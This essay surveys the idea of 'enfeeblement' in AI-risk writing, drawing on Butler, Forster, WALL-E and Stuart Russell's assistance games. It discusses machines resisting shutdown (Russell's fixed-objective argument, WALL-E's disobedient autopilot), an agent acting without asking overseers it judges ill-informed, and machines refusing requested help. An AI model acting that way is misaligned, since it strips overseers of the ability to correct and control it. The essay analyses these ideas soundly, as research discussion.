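# Enfeeblement in contemporary AI-risk writing and risk taxonomies

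## What AI-risk writers mean by enfeeblement

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement means that people delegate so much to machines that they lose the knowledge, skill and initiative to run or direct their own civilisation. This can happen over years or generations without any attack or malfunction, as people hand more and more work to machines that do it well.

The main texts are few and recent. The earliest is *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* followed in 2020, then Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the latter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. MIT's database of published risks, *The AI risk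 repository* (2024), has an entry that mentions enfeeblement. The literature on gradual disempowerment dates from 2025, as does a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The most recent text is a philosophical paper, Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

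These writers use the word in somewhat different senses. *ARCHES* uses it for any scenario in which people grow physically or mentally weaker through AI's help or interference, and proposes continually measuring things such as attention span, numeracy, working memory and physical health as a safeguard. The gravest consequence it describes is indirect, with people whose judgement has declined mismanaging the dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Hendrycks and Mazeika mean something more political, a humanity that has lost its know-how and with it "the ability to self-govern". Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be people's capacity to care about anything. The distinction matters because a population could do worse at arithmetic and still govern itself. The political sense is more common in this literature and is the one used in the definition above.

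### Know-how, incentive and control

The political sense has three parts, which writers tend to treat as one: people lose know-how, the incentive to learn, and effective control of what the machines run. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a team of twelve engineers might maintain the software that pays a country's pensions on behalf of a ministry, while AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write most of the code.

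Suppose that the engineers approve every change the agents make, and that after five years none of them can trace a fault through the code by hand. They have lost know-how, but the incentive to learn remains because the ministry still pays well for the missing skill. The job just gives them no practice. The ministry also keeps control, since it can change the pension rules, reject a release, or bring in outside engineers and replace the whole team. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to divide work between people and AI agents, describes much the same arrangement, in which people stay accountable for outcomes but lack the hands-on experience to deal with a critical failure. The usual name for this loss is deskilling, which covers both people who stop practising a skill and newcomers who never acquire it. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because people often build expertise by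 repeating narrow tasks, and those are the tasks most likely to go to the agents first.

In a case of lost incentive, by contrast, the engineers are still in practice and can repair any part of the system, and the ministry is firmly in charge. But the market price of the engineers' skill has collapsed, and a nineteen-year-old choosing a degree can see that. The system has lost its supply of future engineers, though an inspector who examined it this year would find no fault. The loss might even stay harmless if enough people went on learning to program for its own sake, as people learn the piano.

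A skilled and motivated team may still be unable to change course. Suppose AI agents release four hundred changes a day to a system, banks and tax offices have built their own automated systems on top of it, and stopping it for one afternoon would leave millions of people without money. The engineers could read any one of the changes, but they couldn't stop the system or turn it to a different purpose because a halt would do too much harm. *ARCHES* uses the example of food distribution to argue that switching off a faulty machine, a fine policy for simple machines, becomes politically impossible when a society's basic functions depend on the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to permanent catastrophe, usefully describes control as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI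 operates, which is more than the legal authority to switch a system off.

These losses are easier to separate in one team than in a whole society. A ministry with no competent engineers keeps control of its pensions because it can hire engineers from elsewhere. If no ministry or firm had competent engineers, there would be nobody to hire, and the loss of know-how would have become a loss of control. Preventing this requires much less than universal expertise. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), a paper on education, makes a comparison with democracy, in which citizens delegate lawmaking but still govern themselves, provided that they can understand, criticise and replace their lawmakers. The equivalent for AI is a society in which some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge them, and institutions can revise them.

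### The argument in premises

Reduced to its steps, the argument that most of these writers share runs as follows:

1. Machines become better and cheaper than people at most tasks, intellectual ones included.
2. People and organisations hand those tasks to the machines.
3. As they do so, the practical reasons to learn the tasks weaken.
4. Much of the knowledge that keeps a civilisation going lives only in trained minds, and it lapses when too few new people learn it.
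5. Once it has lapsed, the process is hard to reverse.

Therefore people come to depend on machines for the running of their civilisation, and can no longer direct it.

Premises 1 and 2 already describe a good deal of the software industry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Google is not a typical firm, and nobody has a firm figure for the whole industry, but in a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when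 the firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached finished software. With agents, the obstacle was human review, because reviews took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. People in these firms still check the AI's work before it is used, and a manager who wants the rest of the gain has an obvious motive to automate that review as well.

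None of this yet bears on premise 3. Delegating a task shows only that people would rather not do it today. They can still have reasons to learn it after they no longer need to do it, for instance when somebody has to check the result. The premise becomes more plausible as machines take over the checking too.

Russell argues that libraries do not refute premise 4, because knowledge on paper does nothing until it reaches another person's mind. The premise is that people would lack the knowledge, even if machines held all of it.

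That last concession is a problem for premise 5. A machine that can do a task can probably teach it, so a later generation that wanted its skills back could learn them from machines, which the heirs of a collapsed civilisation could not do. Defenders of the premise have to explain why people would not take the lessons, or could not spare the years needed. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect displaced people to find it hard to re-enter industries that AI has automated. Grey and Segerie describe a spiral in which each delegation is sensible on its own but makes independent action slightly harder, until the skills and social arrangements for doing without AI are gone. These are reasons to expect a long and difficult recovery, but they may not be reasons to expect no recovery at all.

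The argument also needs a further assumption, that people who do not understand a system cannot direct it for long, because its premises lead only to the claim that people cannot do the work, and its conclusion is that they cannot direct it. The assumption is false of a taxi passenger, who can choose the destination and notice on arrival whether it is the right one without knowing how to drive. It seems much more likely to be true of the pension system if no human can check what the agents report about it. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how much independent checking survives, and know-how matters to the argument largely because checking requires some of it.

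Writers on enfeeblement and their critics emphasize different premises. Russell relies most on premises 3, 4 and 5, which concern the decay of learning and the difficulty of restarting it. The Center for AI Safety stresses premise 2, because anyone who declines to delegate is at a competitive disadvantage. Writers on gradual disempowerment also begin from premise 2. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. This argument needs almost nothing from premises 3 and 4, since a person may keep every skill and still lose all influence. General lists of AI risks such as *The AI risk repository* also emphasize delegation, often on a personal scale and under the heading of overreliance, which is trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the user's own interests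 warrant. Anyone who doubts that enfeeblement belongs among the catastrophic risks would gain most by challenging premise 5. Among the proposed remedies, redesigning AI systems would change how people delegate under premise 2, while a cultural movement would try to supply new reasons to learn as the old ones weaken under premise 3.

Premise 5 also determines whether enfeeblement is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster from which people eventually recover does not qualify, even if it harms a tenth of the world's population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for an existential catastrophe that humanity survives. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Ordinary delegation meets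 neither condition. Russell describes reversing enfeeblement as "very hard", which falls short of the second. Grey and Segerie's "practically impossible" comes closer, but this stronger claim needs more support.

### Two senses of alignment

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of making AI do what the people it serves want. *ARCHES* describes the basic case as one system that robustly serves the many goals and interests of one person. It is far less clear, the paper notes, what it would mean to align a system with several people at once, such as the pension software, which serves a ministry, some engineers and several million pensioners. Similarly, Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines should pursue only our objectives, including those we cannot put into words.

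But "what people want" can mean either their immediate requests or their considered preferences, which are what they would want on reflection and over the long run. The difference matters because considered preferences may well include staying capable. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell said that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces and tell you to do it yourself, as parents do with a child at a certain age. Rousse draws the same distinction in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms, between what people want and what they "want to want".

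A junior engineer on the pension team pastes an error message into an AI assistant. An assistant that serves requests returns the corrected code each time. An assistant that serves considered preferences might give a hint on a quiet morning, but return the corrected code at once when payments are due at midnight. To do this, it would need a lot of information about the situation, including whether the engineer wants to become a better engineer or just go home. A wrong guess would be a nuisance or, on larger questions, paternalistic.

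Aligning AI with people's immediate requests does not block the argument for enfeeblement. If anything, it strengthens premise 2, because people delegate most readily to a machine that reliably does as they ask. *ARCHES* lists enfeeblement among the possible side effects of success in building such machines. Aligning AI with people's considered preferences could block the argument at premise 2 or premise 3, but only if people, on reflection, prefer to remain capable and keep using a machine that sometimes refuses them. They may not keep using it, since the junior engineer can always open a rival assistant that fixes the code.

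## The stories of machine dependence that the writers draw on

People worried about depending on machines long before computers existed, and AI-risk writers often borrow their stories to explain enfeeblement. The oldest is by Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand when the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863 under the signature "Cellarius". Butler applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that complicated machines descend from the lever much as complicated animals descend from simple ones. Because people keep and improve the useful machines, and machines improve far faster than anything in nature, he concluded that people were building their own successors.

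Butler expected the machines that succeeded humans to treat them kindly. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably better off than in their present wild state, because the machines would need people to repair and reproduce them. The letter nevertheless ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler replies to the objection that this is impossible by saying that, if so, people are already unable to do without their masters.

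The letter grew into three chapters of Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a remote country with almost no machinery. The inhabitants had destroyed their machines some five hundred years earlier, after a scholar's treatise persuaded them to. In this treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, the scholar fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He warns that the change of roles will be hard to notice, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". To test how dependent people already are, he imagines them stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge, and says they would be extinct in six weeks. Even the sudden loss of steam power, he argues, would bring anarchy, since the population has grown to a size that only steam can feed. The steam example suggests that dependence can be hard to reverse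 even when no skill has been lost, because removing a machine does not return a society that has grown up around it to its earlier state.

The scholar sets out at some length the opposing view that the change will be too gradual to offend anyone, that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, and that most people will accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them better. The scholar answers that the idea of being surpassed is horrifying, and that people who argue otherwise are not worth debating. This answer gives readers who do not feel the horror no reason to change their minds.

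The scholar's one serious opponent is the one who fears that people themselves will decay. This opponent regards machines as extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a pocket-book holds the memory. On this view machines don't threaten to become masters, but they might make people's powers so equal that weakness stopped being a disadvantage. The body could then dwindle until a person was "nothing but soul and mechanism". The Erewhonians sided with the scholar and destroyed 271 years' worth of inventions. The civil war over machinery is said to have halved the population.

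### Wells and Forster

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a Victorian inventor known as the Time Traveller visits the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small and gentle people who eat fruit, do no work and live in decaying palaces. They have forgotten how to make fire, and when one of them is drowning, none of the others tries to help. The Time Traveller first thinks that humanity solved all its problems, and that strength and intelligence faded once nothing required them. Then he discovers the Morlocks, pale creatures who tend machinery underground and come up on dark nights to eat the Eloi. He now supposes that the Eloi descend from a leisured class and the Morlocks from the workers who supported it. The Morlocks still clothe the Eloi, perhaps out of old habit, and keep them as livestock.

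Wells's *The Time Machine* is only a partial precedent for enfeeblement, because the Eloi depend on the Morlocks, who are also descended from humans, rather than on intelligent machines. But the novel gives a cause of decline that Butler's scholar does not, since he expects humans to fall behind mainly because machines improve faster. The Time Traveller thinks intelligence exists to deal with change and danger, so a species that abolishes both will lose it. He thinks the Morlocks have kept more initiative than the Eloi because even very good machinery occasionally needs some thought. He admits that all of this may be wrong.

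E. M. Forster, the English novelist, later described his story *The Machine Stops* (1909) as a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". The phrase fits the well-run world state of *A Modern Utopia* (1905) better than it fits *The Time Machine*, where the Morlocks eat the people living in the apparent paradise. The story can be read as an answer to both books, since it shares a single world order with *A Modern Utopia* and people made feeble by comfort with *The Time Machine*. But Forster puts everyone underground and has no equivalent of the Morlocks, who keep their wits by tending machinery. Even the people who tend his Machine barely understand it.

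The main character, Vashti, lectures on the history of music from a small underground room that she almost never leaves. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the world and wants to see her in person, which she finds slightly indecent. The Machine supplies food, clothes, baths, music, literature and conversation at the press of a button, and medical equipment descends from the ceiling when she feels ill. If she drops the Book of the Machine, its instruction manual, the floor lifts it back up. The floor on the way to an air-ship can't do this, and a passenger who drops his copy there feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him, then leaves the Book where it fell. Disuse only partly explains such weakness, because officials also examine every infant and kill those likely to grow strong. The modern argument has no counterpart to this second cause.

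People understand less of the Machine as they specialise. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. As people learn their own duties better, they know less about their neighbours' duties, until nobody in the world understands the whole, though everyone may be competent at their own job. People also lose the habit of checking anything for themselves. The authorities abolish the respirators that allowed visits to the surface, and a celebrated lecturer advises the public to prefer ideas that have passed through ten other minds.

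Meanwhile people have come to treat the manual as scripture. Early in the story Vashti kisses her Book three times before looking up an air-ship timetable in it, though she later insists that she worships nothing. In time people worship openly, reciting numbers from the Book for comfort, and some pray to the Mending Apparatus, which carries out repairs. Anyone who rejects the minimum required belief risks "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface and, as far as anyone knows, death.

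The first faults are small. Gasping noises spoil Vashti's music, so she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the first committee. After a while she hears the gasps as part of the tune, and others get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus confesses that the apparatus itself needs repair. There is talk of emergency measures, and the people of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

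Finally the communication system stops without warning. Light and air then fail, and the people in the city die in the dark, including Vashti and Kuno. Before he dies, Kuno tells her that he has met people living in hiding on the surface. Humanity therefore survives with some prospect of a fresh start, so the catastrophe would not count as existential.

### WALL-E, and who cites which story

The animated film *WALL-E* (2008) is a modern version of these stories. Humans have left an Earth buried in rubbish and lived for seven hundred years on a starship, where robots look after them. They are too fat to walk comfortably, so they ride in floating chairs and talk to one another through screens, much as Forster's characters do. Unlike Forster's Machine, the ship still works. When a robot brings back a living plant, proof that Earth can support life again, the captain wants to go home. The autopilot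 refuses because a company executive ordered it centuries ago never to return. The captain struggles to his feet and switches it off by hand, and the passengers go back to Earth to learn farming.

The Center for AI Safety compares enfeebled humanity to the people in *WALL-E*, which suits its political sense of the word. The passengers' weakness is a political problem, and not just a private misfortune, because they can't turn the ship round when they want to.

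Russell prefers Forster's *The Machine Stops*, which he retells at length in *Human Compatible*. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he used the story to illustrate a human race without purpose, which he called a disaster, like nuclear war and runaway climate change. His essay *If We Succeed* (2022) cites it as a picture of people growing weaker while machines manage their civilisation.

The same essay mentions *Erewhon* while discussing how to stop a malicious person from deploying an unsafe AI system. Russell notes that in *Erewhon* and in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* the solution is to ban intelligent machines altogether, but he leaves aside Butler's long passages on comfort and dependence. In a 1951 lecture, the computer scientist Alan Turing predicted that machines would at some stage take control in the way that *Erewhon* describes. Russell quotes this prediction but stops just before the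 reference to Butler.

Wells appears less often in this literature. Russell's essay cites Butler, Herbert and Forster but not Wells, who is also missing from the list of books and films published with the 80,000 Hours interview. This is a little surprising, since the Eloi are probably the best-known enfeebled people in fiction. Perhaps writers who want to warn about helpful machines find the story less useful because the Morlocks, who look after the Eloi, also eat them.

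### What the stories can support

These stories make a mechanism vivid, but they are not evidence that it will occur. Forster chose to have nobody understand the whole Machine, and could as easily have included an engineer who did. Butler was frank about the weakness of arguing in this way. When some reviewers took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, he replied in the preface to the second edition that they were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book. If fiction did count as evidence, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which the 80,000 Hours list includes, would count against enfeeblement, because in them immensely capable machines run a society whose people mostly live long, free and enjoyable lives.

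A story can show how a series of believable steps might lead somewhere bad, and so suggest what to look for in real institutions. Vashti's complaints about her music are a good example. For the ministry whose AI agents maintain the pension software, the equivalent check would be whether a pensioner who notices a wrong payment can still reach someone able to correct it, or whether the complaint just circulates among automated systems.

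The main difficulty in applying Forster's story to AI is that his characters die because the Machine breaks down. The Machine can repair a good deal of damage. When Kuno breaks out to the surface, the Mending Apparatus closes the gap behind him and sends out long white tubes to drag him back. But nothing can mend the Mending Apparatus itself. Capable AI might be able to correct its own software, build replacement hardware and maintain its repair systems. People would then keep receiving what they need, and their ignorance of engineering would not kill them.

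Defenders of the analogy could answer that a self-repairing system may still fail. If the same AI does the work, the repairs and the inspections, one fault could affect all three without anyone noticing, and a war could damage everything at once. These risks are a good reason to keep backups and some trained engineers. But they depend on the AI being less reliable than its supporters expect, so a worry about AI that works has to rest on people losing control or purpose.

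Both are present in Forster's story before anything breaks. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but every bed in the world is the same size, and changing them would mean altering too much of the Machine. Air-ships fly empty because it is easier to keep them running than to stop them. The Central Committee announces major changes but doesn't really cause them. Kuno complains that "we cannot make it do our will now" while everything is still in good working order.

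Lost purpose is more a matter of judgement. When Kuno tells his mother that he found his own way out, she doesn't understand what he means. March-Russel's *When the Machine Stops* emphasises this side of the story, describing it as a tale of technological alienation that comments on our shrinking capacity to picture and share an alternative reality. Yet Vashti has thousands of acquaintances, enjoys her work and believes she is becoming more spiritual. If a life goes well when it satisfies the wants of the person living it, hers goes fairly well until the Machine begins to fail. Somebody who holds that view could dismiss her lack of purpose, as the contented majority in *Erewhon* would, but would find it harder to dismiss her lack of control, because people without control can't change an arrangement that has stopped suiting them.

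One reply to the point about breakdown is that self-maintenance would make dependence worse by making it more lasting. In Forster's story, the Machine's collapse kills the people who depend on it but also ends the dependence, and the people on the surface are hiding until that happens. If the Machine had never stopped, they would have gone on hiding and everyone else would have stayed in their rooms. Self-maintenance would also take away people's leverage. Butler's machines treat people well because they need them, and Forster's Kuno suspects that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them.

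The reply is right about permanence, but permanence makes a situation worse only if it was already bad. Humanity has depended on farming for thousands of years and could no longer feed itself without it, yet few people call that a disaster. Self-maintenance alone doesn't make dependence permanent either, since people could still learn from the AI or ask for control back, if they wanted to and it still obeyed them. In *WALL-E*, the captain still wants to go home seven hundred years into the voyage, but the autopilot disobeys him, and the passengers get back to Earth only because it has an off switch he can reach.

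## Stuart Russell: the problem that remains when machines serve human preferences

Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the leading AI textbook, has argued for years that researchers are building machines with the same flaw as the autopilot in *WALL-E*, which follows its orders even when people want something else. He argues that they could build machines without this flaw, and much of his book *Human Compatible* explains how. His argument about enfeeblement, in the book's last three pages, concerns what could go wrong even if those machines worked as intended.

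### Machines that are unsure what people want

AI is usually built on what Russell calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will usually leave out something important. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from the book, Russell explains that the machine will also protect itself, even without a survival instinct. It can't achieve its objective while it is off, so almost any fixed objective gives a capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off.

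In place of the standard model, Russell proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers more than requests. In *If We Succeed*, Russell defines them over complete futures, so a person who would rather live in a world where people can still set a broken leg has a preference that counts, even if they never mention it to a machine. Behaviour is only evidence of preferences, and it sometimes misleads. A machine that saw a chess player make a losing move would be wrong to conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell's machines are therefore meant to serve considered preferences. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview with Robert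 Wiblin of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that the first principle already covers enfeeblement, because in the long run people do not want it.

### The assistance game

Russell and several colleagues turned the principles into a formal model, the assistance game, which they originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest version has one person and one machine, and Russell describes it in roughly these steps:

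1. The person knows the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person values them. The machine's job is to get the highest score, but it doesn't know the rule.
2. The machine begins with a prior, which is a probability for each rule that the person might have.
3. The person does something. This may be a choice, a command, a request, or nothing at all.
4. The machine raises the probability of the rules that would explain this behaviour and lowers the others.
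5. The machine acts on its new estimate, asks a question, or leaves the decision to the person. Then the cycle repeats.

An airline website that asks whether you prefer an aisle or a window seat does a trivial version of this. In the full game, unlike in ordinary observation, the person knows that the machine is learning and may deliberately teach it. For example, a cook might chop one onion slowly to show a robot how thin the slices should be. The robot should treat this as a lesson, not as evidence that the cook likes working slowly.

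The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose that the AI agent maintaining a ministry's pension software finds two sets of records that look like duplicates. The agent estimates a 70% chance that the ministry would want them merged, in which case merging would gain 10 points, and a 30% chance that the law requires separate records, in which case merging would lose 20 points. If the agent merges them at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. But if it announces its plan and leaves the off switch within reach of an official who knows the law, the official will stop a harmful merger and allow a useful one. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7 points, so the agent does better by its own standard when the off switch works.

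In general, if an action has an unknown value *u* to the person, letting a well-informed person veto it is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than either the average of *u* or 0. The advantage disappears when the machine is certain that the action is good, which is why a machine with a fixed objective gains nothing from the switch. Russell therefore says that the uncertain machine has a "nonnegative incentive" to let people turn it off. The machine can also learn from an attempt to turn it off. In his Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, Scott Alexander imagines a machine that has misunderstood an order for paperclips and starts turning the owner's dog into them. When the owner shouts and lunges for the switch, the machine learns that it has been doing the wrong thing and has no reason to resist.

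The pension example depends on the official knowing the law. If the official is only guessing, and so is wrong half the time, leaving the switch within reach is worth 0.5 points and merging at once is worth 1, so the agent has a reason to merge without asking. Enfeeblement would create this problem, because officials who no longer understood their pension system would be guessing. Wiblin raised a related worry when introducing the 2020 interview, that children who never have to do anything may not grow up well informed enough to work out what they want AI to do.

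The robot's prior is another weak point. Alexander recounts an example of Russell's in which a robot has good evidence that a person values paperclips at 80 cents each, when the person actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will correct the mistake if the robot's prior rules out values that depend on the day, but if the prior includes every conceivable possibility, the robot never learns anything general. Similarly, a machine whose prior left out the wish to stay capable by solving some problems unaided would take each request for help as a sign that the person wants more of it.

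Russell reports that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which widen the range of things the person can do. Whether this protects skill depends on what counts as something a person can do. If things done with the machine's help count, a machine that is always ready to translate, calculate and drive widens the range enormously, even though the person may end up unable to do any of these things alone.

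### A trillion years of teaching

Russell begins the closing argument of *Human Compatible* by estimating that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Civilisation could continue only if each generation learned how to run it. Books helped, but Russell said in a talk (GoTranscript, *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*) that they can't run a civilisation for us. He described the teaching as an unbroken chain going back tens of thousands of generations, and asked what would happen if it broke.

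Machines can increasingly use knowledge as well as store it, so for the first time civilisation could continue without anybody learning how it works. Russell expects this change to be very hard to reverse once the practical incentive to teach the next generation has gone, and a trillion years of cumulative learning would in a real sense be lost.

Russell then considers the objection that suitably designed machines would never let this happen. He agrees that such machines might well understand that people value their autonomy and competence, might insist that people remain responsible for their own well-being, and would sometimes "say no". But he replies that "we myopic, lazy humans may disagree". He describes a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices add up to a result that is bad for everyone. Any one person may see no point in years of hard study to acquire skills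 that machines already have, but if everybody thinks this way, humanity loses its autonomy. The solution, he writes, "seems to be cultural, not technical", and would involve teaching people to value ability over self-indulgence.

Russell does not explain what happens when a person disagrees with the machine's refusal. The assistance game makes this question difficult, because a machine that lets people switch it off can't enforce its refusals. Its owner, like the junior engineer on the pension team, can turn to a competing machine that is more likely to comply.

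The machine also has to decide whether the owner's insistence is evidence of what they really want, in which case it should give in, or a moment of weakness, like the losing move in the chess game, in which case it should keep refusing. But a machine that dismisses a person's insistence as weakness could dismiss an attempt to switch it off on some of the same grounds. Russell could reply that a machine can refuse to do your homework without stopping you from turning it off. This seems right, and it preserves human control, but the owner could still buy another machine that will do the homework.

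The book ends by comparing such machines to parents. Russell writes that parents have to keep adjusting how much they do for a growing child, and that at some point the child realises the parent could tie the child's shoelaces but is choosing not to. He asks whether superior machines will treat the human race like a child forever. "I suspect not," he answers, partly because children can't switch their parents off. People could switch the machines off, which protects their freedom but makes them less likely to learn to do things for themselves. A parent's refusal to help works largely because the child can't switch the parent off or find a more obliging one.

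### One position or three?

In the 2020 interview, Russell made the machine that refuses to help sound more like a solution. He said that people ask whether his approach would eliminate human autonomy, and that the answer is "of course, no", because a properly designed machine would intervene only to the extent that people kept their autonomy. His example was a machine that won't tie your shoelaces, which Wiblin found "interestingly patronizing". Russell agreed that comparing machines to parents was wrong, since people are supposed to be in charge of the machines and do not want to be their children. But about half an hour later, he said that he had no solution to the enfeeblement problem.

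These remarks are consistent if the first describes what a good machine would do and the second describes how people might respond. A machine could leave its owner to tie their own shoelaces, and the owner could still prefer a machine that ties them.

Russell describes this possibility more explicitly in *If We Succeed*. He argues that a golden age need not follow even if researchers solve the technical problems. He classes enfeeblement as a form of misuse, alongside criminals deploying unsafe AI. The machines might volunteer to stand back and make people exert themselves. "But exertion is tiring," Russell writes, so people might design machines that care a little less about humanity's long-term vigour and are a little more helpful than the machines would otherwise wish to be. He calls this slope "very slippery indeed".

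The three accounts are best read as one position, with the later ones adding detail. In all of them, a well-designed machine would limit its help, and the danger comes from people who don't want it to. In the 2019 account, the person at fault is mainly the learner who decides not to study, while in the 2022 account it is the designer who makes the machine too obliging.

This difference affects the choice of remedy. A law can stop a company from selling a particular kind of assistant, but it can hardly make an adult want to learn engineering. Earlier in the same chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that software might one day have to follow approved design templates before it could be sold or connected to the internet. In principle, such a template could require assistants to leave people some of the work. If the 2022 account is right, then "cultural, not technical" is too strong,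 although passing and keeping such a rule would still take a culture that values ability.

Russell's usual reasons for expecting safety rules are weaker for enfeeblement. He argues that companies have an incentive to support rigorous standards because one failure could damage a whole industry, and in the 2020 interview he said that a medium-sized disaster like Chernobyl would make people pay more attention to how AI is designed. Enfeeblement might never produce such a disaster, and customers are satisfied with an assistant that is slightly too helpful. Wiblin, summarizing the book, says that few people would buy an AI that serves everyone's welfare equally, because it might neglect its owner to help needier strangers. An assistant that tells its owner to do the work unaided would probably not sell well either.

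The accounts also emphasise different losses: autonomy and accumulated knowledge in the book, and purpose in the 2020 interview. Russell said in the interview that a society like that of Banks's Culture novels, in which it is unclear whether humans have any real power, "might be fine" if people could trust the machines completely. If he meant this, the political sense of enfeeblement does not fully capture his worry, because a society's purpose does not depend only on whether it keeps formal control.

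### Russell in 2025 and 2026

Russell has continued to defend the technical proposal. He described assistance games as an approach that "seems promising" in the abstract of a February 2025 talk at Oxford, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, but said that it leaves open questions, some of them familiar to moral philosophers and regulators. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises the aim as AI whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees. Even a complete proof that a machine would behave as intended would not answer the argument about enfeeblement, which concerns what people do with the machine.

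A year later Russell spoke to the news agency AFP at a summit in New Delhi, mostly about extinction and the race between AI companies. Katie Forster (2026), in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, reports that he also said a machine that takes over all of a person's cognitive functions, such as answering questions, making decisions and making plans, turns that person into "less than a human being". He added that young people do not want this, and that he sensed a growing backlash among them.

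This is more hopeful than *Human Compatible*, where people have to learn to value ability. If Russell is right about the backlash, some already do. But this is his impression, not a survey finding, and the book's argument is a reason to treat it with caution. In a tragedy of the commons, people can sincerely dislike the overall result and still make the choices that produce it. For example, a student may resent what AI is doing to education and still use it for tomorrow's essay.

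Russell also told Forster that companies are creating "human imitators", whose natural use is to replace humans. In the assistance game, by contrast, the machine tries to work out what a person would want done rather than copy what a person would do. In 2019 Russell assumed for the sake of argument that machines would be well designed, and argued that enfeeblement could happen anyway. If people instead get imitators that are not designed to stand back, his argument depends less on human weakness, since people could become enfeebled without overruling or redesigning the machines.

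### What the argument assumes about people

The phrase "myopic, lazy humans" combines several explanations that call for different responses. The tragedy of the commons requires neither myopia nor laziness. An industrious, far-sighted person might badly want humanity to keep its engineers and still notice that one more engineer makes no measurable difference. Such people would probably vote for a law that made everyone do a share of the learning. Myopic people, by contrast, would benefit from the learning themselves but keep putting it off, and they might later be glad that a machine had refused to help them.

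Laziness is a harder problem for Russell. If people think carefully and still prefer an easy life, he can't call their choice a mistake by the standard of their own preferences. His argument depends on people not wanting, in the long run, to be enfeebled. This is plausible, and many people would say so if asked, but it is an empirical claim about billions of people, and he offers little evidence for it.

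The argument also assumes that people learn chiefly because they have to. Wiblin doubted this in the 2020 interview, saying that many people are curious enough to learn things that are useless in their jobs, and that AI could make lessons extremely entertaining. Russell answered that curiosity itself depends on culture, citing children raised by wolves, who do not write poetry or try to learn physics. He argued that modern culture rewards learning, with everything from school grades to Nobel prizes, mostly because learning has been useful. Once learning stops being useful, he thinks, this system of rewards might decay very rapidly.

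The wolf children support only part of this. They grow up without language or human company, so they are evidence that curiosity needs a culture, but not that the culture needs a practical purpose. Chess is a more relevant case, because people still spend years learning to play well even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Russell could reply that chess players live in a society that admires skill for practical reasons, and that chess might not survive long without those reasons. Nobody can rule this out yet, because no society has ever lost nearly all of its practical reasons to learn.

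Another of Russell's examples weakens his argument by making rapid decay look less certain and a cultural remedy look more feasible. To show how adaptable people are, he mentions a society whose members dragged ropes studded with thorns across their tongues. He attributes the practice to the Incas, though the famous carvings of something similar are Maya. If a culture can persuade people to do that, it can presumably persuade them to learn calculus without the prospect of a job.

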